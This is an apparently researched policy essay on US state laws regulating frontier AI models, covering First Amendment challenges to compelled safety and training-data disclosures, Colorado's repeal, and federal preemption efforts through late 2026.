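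New York kept a stricter 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Its fines rise to $3 million for repeat violations (Chip Dispatch, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026). It dropped mandatory outside evaluation and the whistleblower protections that California had kept. Illinois made outside evaluation compulsory. By October 2026, three states had such laws by AEI's count (*Regulating the Frontier*, 2026), and similar bills were pending in Michigan and Massachusetts.

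### Which reports the courts allow

Apart from the design code case, the main precedent on compelled reports concerns AB 587, a California social media law. It required large platforms to post their terms of service and send the Attorney General reports on them. The reports had to explain how the terms defined and addressed hate speech, extremism, disinformation, harassment and foreign political interference, and to include statistics on flagged content, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *California Social Media Platform Reporting Mandate Likely Violates the First Amendment*. X, formerly Twitter, sued, but a district judge applied the lenient test for factual disclosures and refused to block the law.

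On 4 September 2024, less than three weeks after the Ninth Circuit's ruling on impact assessments, the same judge wrote the opinion in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (Smith, 2024) that reversed the lower court's decision. It treated a company's account of what counts as hate speech as opinion on a disputed subject rather than advertising, so strict scrutiny applied. The law failed that test because California could have asked for less. *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Much of California's Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law (AB 587)* (2024), on Eric Goldman's blog, explains that the state might, for example, have required a company to disclose whether it moderated certain categories of speech without having to define them.

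xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has made a version of this argument against AB 2013, a California law that mainly requires developers to disclose facts. Since January 2026, anyone who offers a generative AI system to Californians has had to publish a summary of its training data under 12 headings, including where the data came from, whether the company licensed it and whether it contains personal information. xAI sued on 29 December 2025, claiming that the law compels speech, takes trade secrets without compensation and is too vague.

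Judge Jesus Bernal refused xAI an injunction on 4 March 2026. He thought the summaries were probably commercial speech, because they help people compare products, and applied intermediate scrutiny. He also complained of xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals" (quoted in Bloomberg Law, *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law*, 2026). NetChoice lost part of its case a week later because of much the same weakness. But Bernal added that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits" (quoted in MLex, 2026).

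The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November. One judge asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* The court had not ruled by 28 November. The factual disclosure requirement has lasted, as predicted, but only for eleven months so far, and the judge who upheld it also gave a warning.

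*First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) advises legislators to ask companies for facts instead of judgments, tie disclosures to products, and avoid making companies adopt the government's view of a disputed issue. It also shows why limiting a law to factual disclosures may not protect it. Although weedkiller is not a heated political topic, courts have blocked cancer warnings about the weedkiller glyphosate because scientists disagreed about the risk.

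SB 53 requires disclosures on both sides of this line. A safety framework describes a company's existing policy, and the judges in X's case suggested that a state may require companies to disclose such policies. A summary of a catastrophic-risk assessment is closer to an opinion about harm. But a developer can test whether its model gives expert-level help with a nerve agent, whereas no test can settle which posts about eating disorders are harmful. The developer also uses its own thresholds, so it doesn't have to adopt the state's view.

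Penalizing developers for breaking their own frameworks is a less obvious weakness. Judge Freeman blocked a similar duty in California's 2022 design code because it let officials second-guess editorial decisions. Safety testing involves much less editorial judgment, but deciding which answers a model should refuse involves some.

No company appears to have sued over SB 53 or the RAISE Act by early December 2026, so the prediction that courts will block duties to give opinions before other duties is untested for frontier AI laws. Neither law has much resembling the rules on default settings, which have been the easiest part of the design codes to defend.

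Colorado offers a partial test. Its 2024 act required companies to assess in writing whether their systems could discriminate, which is a judgment about harm. xAI sued in April 2026 (Mills, 2026, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*), and the legislature repealed the act the following month. The replacement drops the assessments and keeps notices and human review. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) describes this as a shift in focus from the technology to its outcomes.

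This follows the same pattern as the design codes, except that no court had ruled. Businesses had complained about the act's cost for two years, and the lawsuit was one of several pressures. They still object to the replacement's draft rules. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked for at least a year to comply on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce. The attorney general had offered only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations".

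The prediction that later laws copy the latest ruling should also be corrected to say that drafters copy the text that most recently survived review by a governor or a judge. Drafters of frontier AI laws copied the last text a governor had signed and avoided the one he had vetoed. RAISE and SB 53 both omit the shutdown duty in the vetoed SB 1047. The sponsors of Vermont's design code likewise rewrote it after a veto.

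### What spreads through the product

Developers publish safety frameworks on their websites, so a framework published for Californians is available to everyone. This is the easiest kind of compliance, and developers were publishing frameworks worldwide before any law required it. Training-data summaries are nearly as easy to publish when they are vague. OpenAI's California summary groups its data into broad sources such as public material, partnerships and synthetic data, so an illustrator who wants to know whether the company used her drawings can learn very little from it.

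Duties that cost more to comply with have faced more resistance. Meta refused to sign the EU code, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. SB 53 and RAISE both lost their requirements for outside evaluation during legislative negotiations.

But costly rules for frontier AI may not stay local. An app can make profiles private in London and public in Ohio, but a developer trains a model once, at great expense, and normally tests it before release. An evaluator working under Illinois law would therefore examine much the same model that people use in Texas. If Illinois enforces its rule, other states could benefit without passing their own. Bradford's condition of non-divisibility, which fitted the design codes poorly, fits model testing much better.

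Access to a model is easier to divide by nationality or market. On 12 June 2026 the US government used export controls to block non-US citizens from two of Anthropic's models, Mythos and Fable. Companies can also withhold a product from a market with rules they dislike, so an expensive testing duty might delay a release instead of making the model safer.

### Washington's attempts to stop the states

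Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in 2025 and dropped it. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws and threatened some of their federal funding. The order singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination for criticism. It also called for a federal law to override state AI laws, except those on child safety.

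That exception applies only to what the administration should propose to Congress, and the order's instructions to the task force contain no equivalent. The White House's legislative recommendations of March 2026 would spare generally applicable laws that protect children, such as bans on sexual abuse images. A law written specifically for companion chatbots may not qualify. A design code that never mentions AI has a stronger case, although its limits on profiling also apply to recommendation algorithms.

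In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would suspend state AI laws for three years. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) says the suspension would cover laws on AI development, which would put SB 53, RAISE and the Illinois act most at risk. In exchange, the bill would require audits twice a year of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). This requirement would be stricter than the laws in California and New York, which had both dropped compulsory audits. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and a safety group said in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

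State laws remained in place at the end of November. EPIC, the privacy group that had defended California's design code, argues that neither a president nor an agency can erase them (Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026). An executive order indeed can't repeal a state statute, but an administration can sue or withhold money. After the Democrats' gains in the midterms, Athena Smith expects the patchwork of state laws to continue but sees a possible opening for a federal standard (*What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, 2026).

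New York signed RAISE in the same month as the executive order, and Illinois passed its act in 2026, although Shipan and Volden's coercion route suggests that the threat of preemption should have slowed states down. Colorado is the only state that retreated and the only one the order had criticised, so federal pressure may have contributed.

Blunter controls have not overtaken safety frameworks. California tried one first, the shutdown duty in SB 1047, and it failed. The federal government has since imposed the June export controls, which are also blunt and took effect without a new statute or a vote. A serious accident could make such controls popular, much as the deaths of teenagers sped up the chatbot laws.

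### How far the comparison holds

The most obvious difference is that frontier AI rules cover far fewer companies than design codes do. California's design code covers ticket sellers and ride-hailing apps as well as Instagram. Epoch AI estimates, cited by CSIS, show only three known models above 10^26 operations in May 2026, from two companies. This is probably an undercount, since developers rarely publish the figures, but the true number of companies is still small.

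Frontier AI rules cover few companies, which makes agreement easier because legislators can negotiate with everyone they intend to regulate. The small number could also make lawsuits easier. NetChoice lost ground in 2026 because it could not describe all the services the design code covers. A challenger to SB 53 could describe every covered company in a few pages, so SB 53 might lack the protection that an incomplete record gave the design code.

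States have a stronger reason to regulate frontier models than social media. Experts dispute whether social media harms children's mental health, whereas a state may clearly try to prevent a biological attack. People do disagree about how likely an AI-assisted attack is and whether a published framework would prevent one, and a court applying strict scrutiny would ask the second question.

Frontier laws also regulate less speech. A design code affects what millions of people see and post, while SB 53 mostly affects what a few companies say about their own work. I think this is the best reason to expect the frontier laws to do better in court, although the documents they require are still speech.

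Security concerns also involve the federal government, which was largely absent from the history of the design codes. In 2026 its Center for AI Standards and Innovation agreed to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, adding to existing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. A June executive order set up a voluntary system for this pre-release access. Because the federal government has its own tools and reasons to want control, preemption threatens frontier laws more than it threatens rules about children's default settings.

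The difference that most complicates the predictions is that companies had written safety frameworks before legislators required them. British regulators asked companies to change their products, and the companies mostly did so shortly before the deadline. According to SB 53's findings, major developers had already made frameworks an industry best practice. Anthropic published a proposed transparency law in 2025 while legislators were working on theirs. When a law requires what companies already do, we can't credit it with their behaviour, and its spread may show only that they found it acceptable.

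The voluntary frameworks were uneven, though, so the laws may still matter. CSIS cites the Future of Life Institute's 2025 safety index, in which only three of seven companies reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks. SB 53 requires the large developers it covers to publish summaries of their risk assessments and lets the Attorney General seek penalties for false statements about catastrophic risk, but it sets no standard for the quality of their tests.
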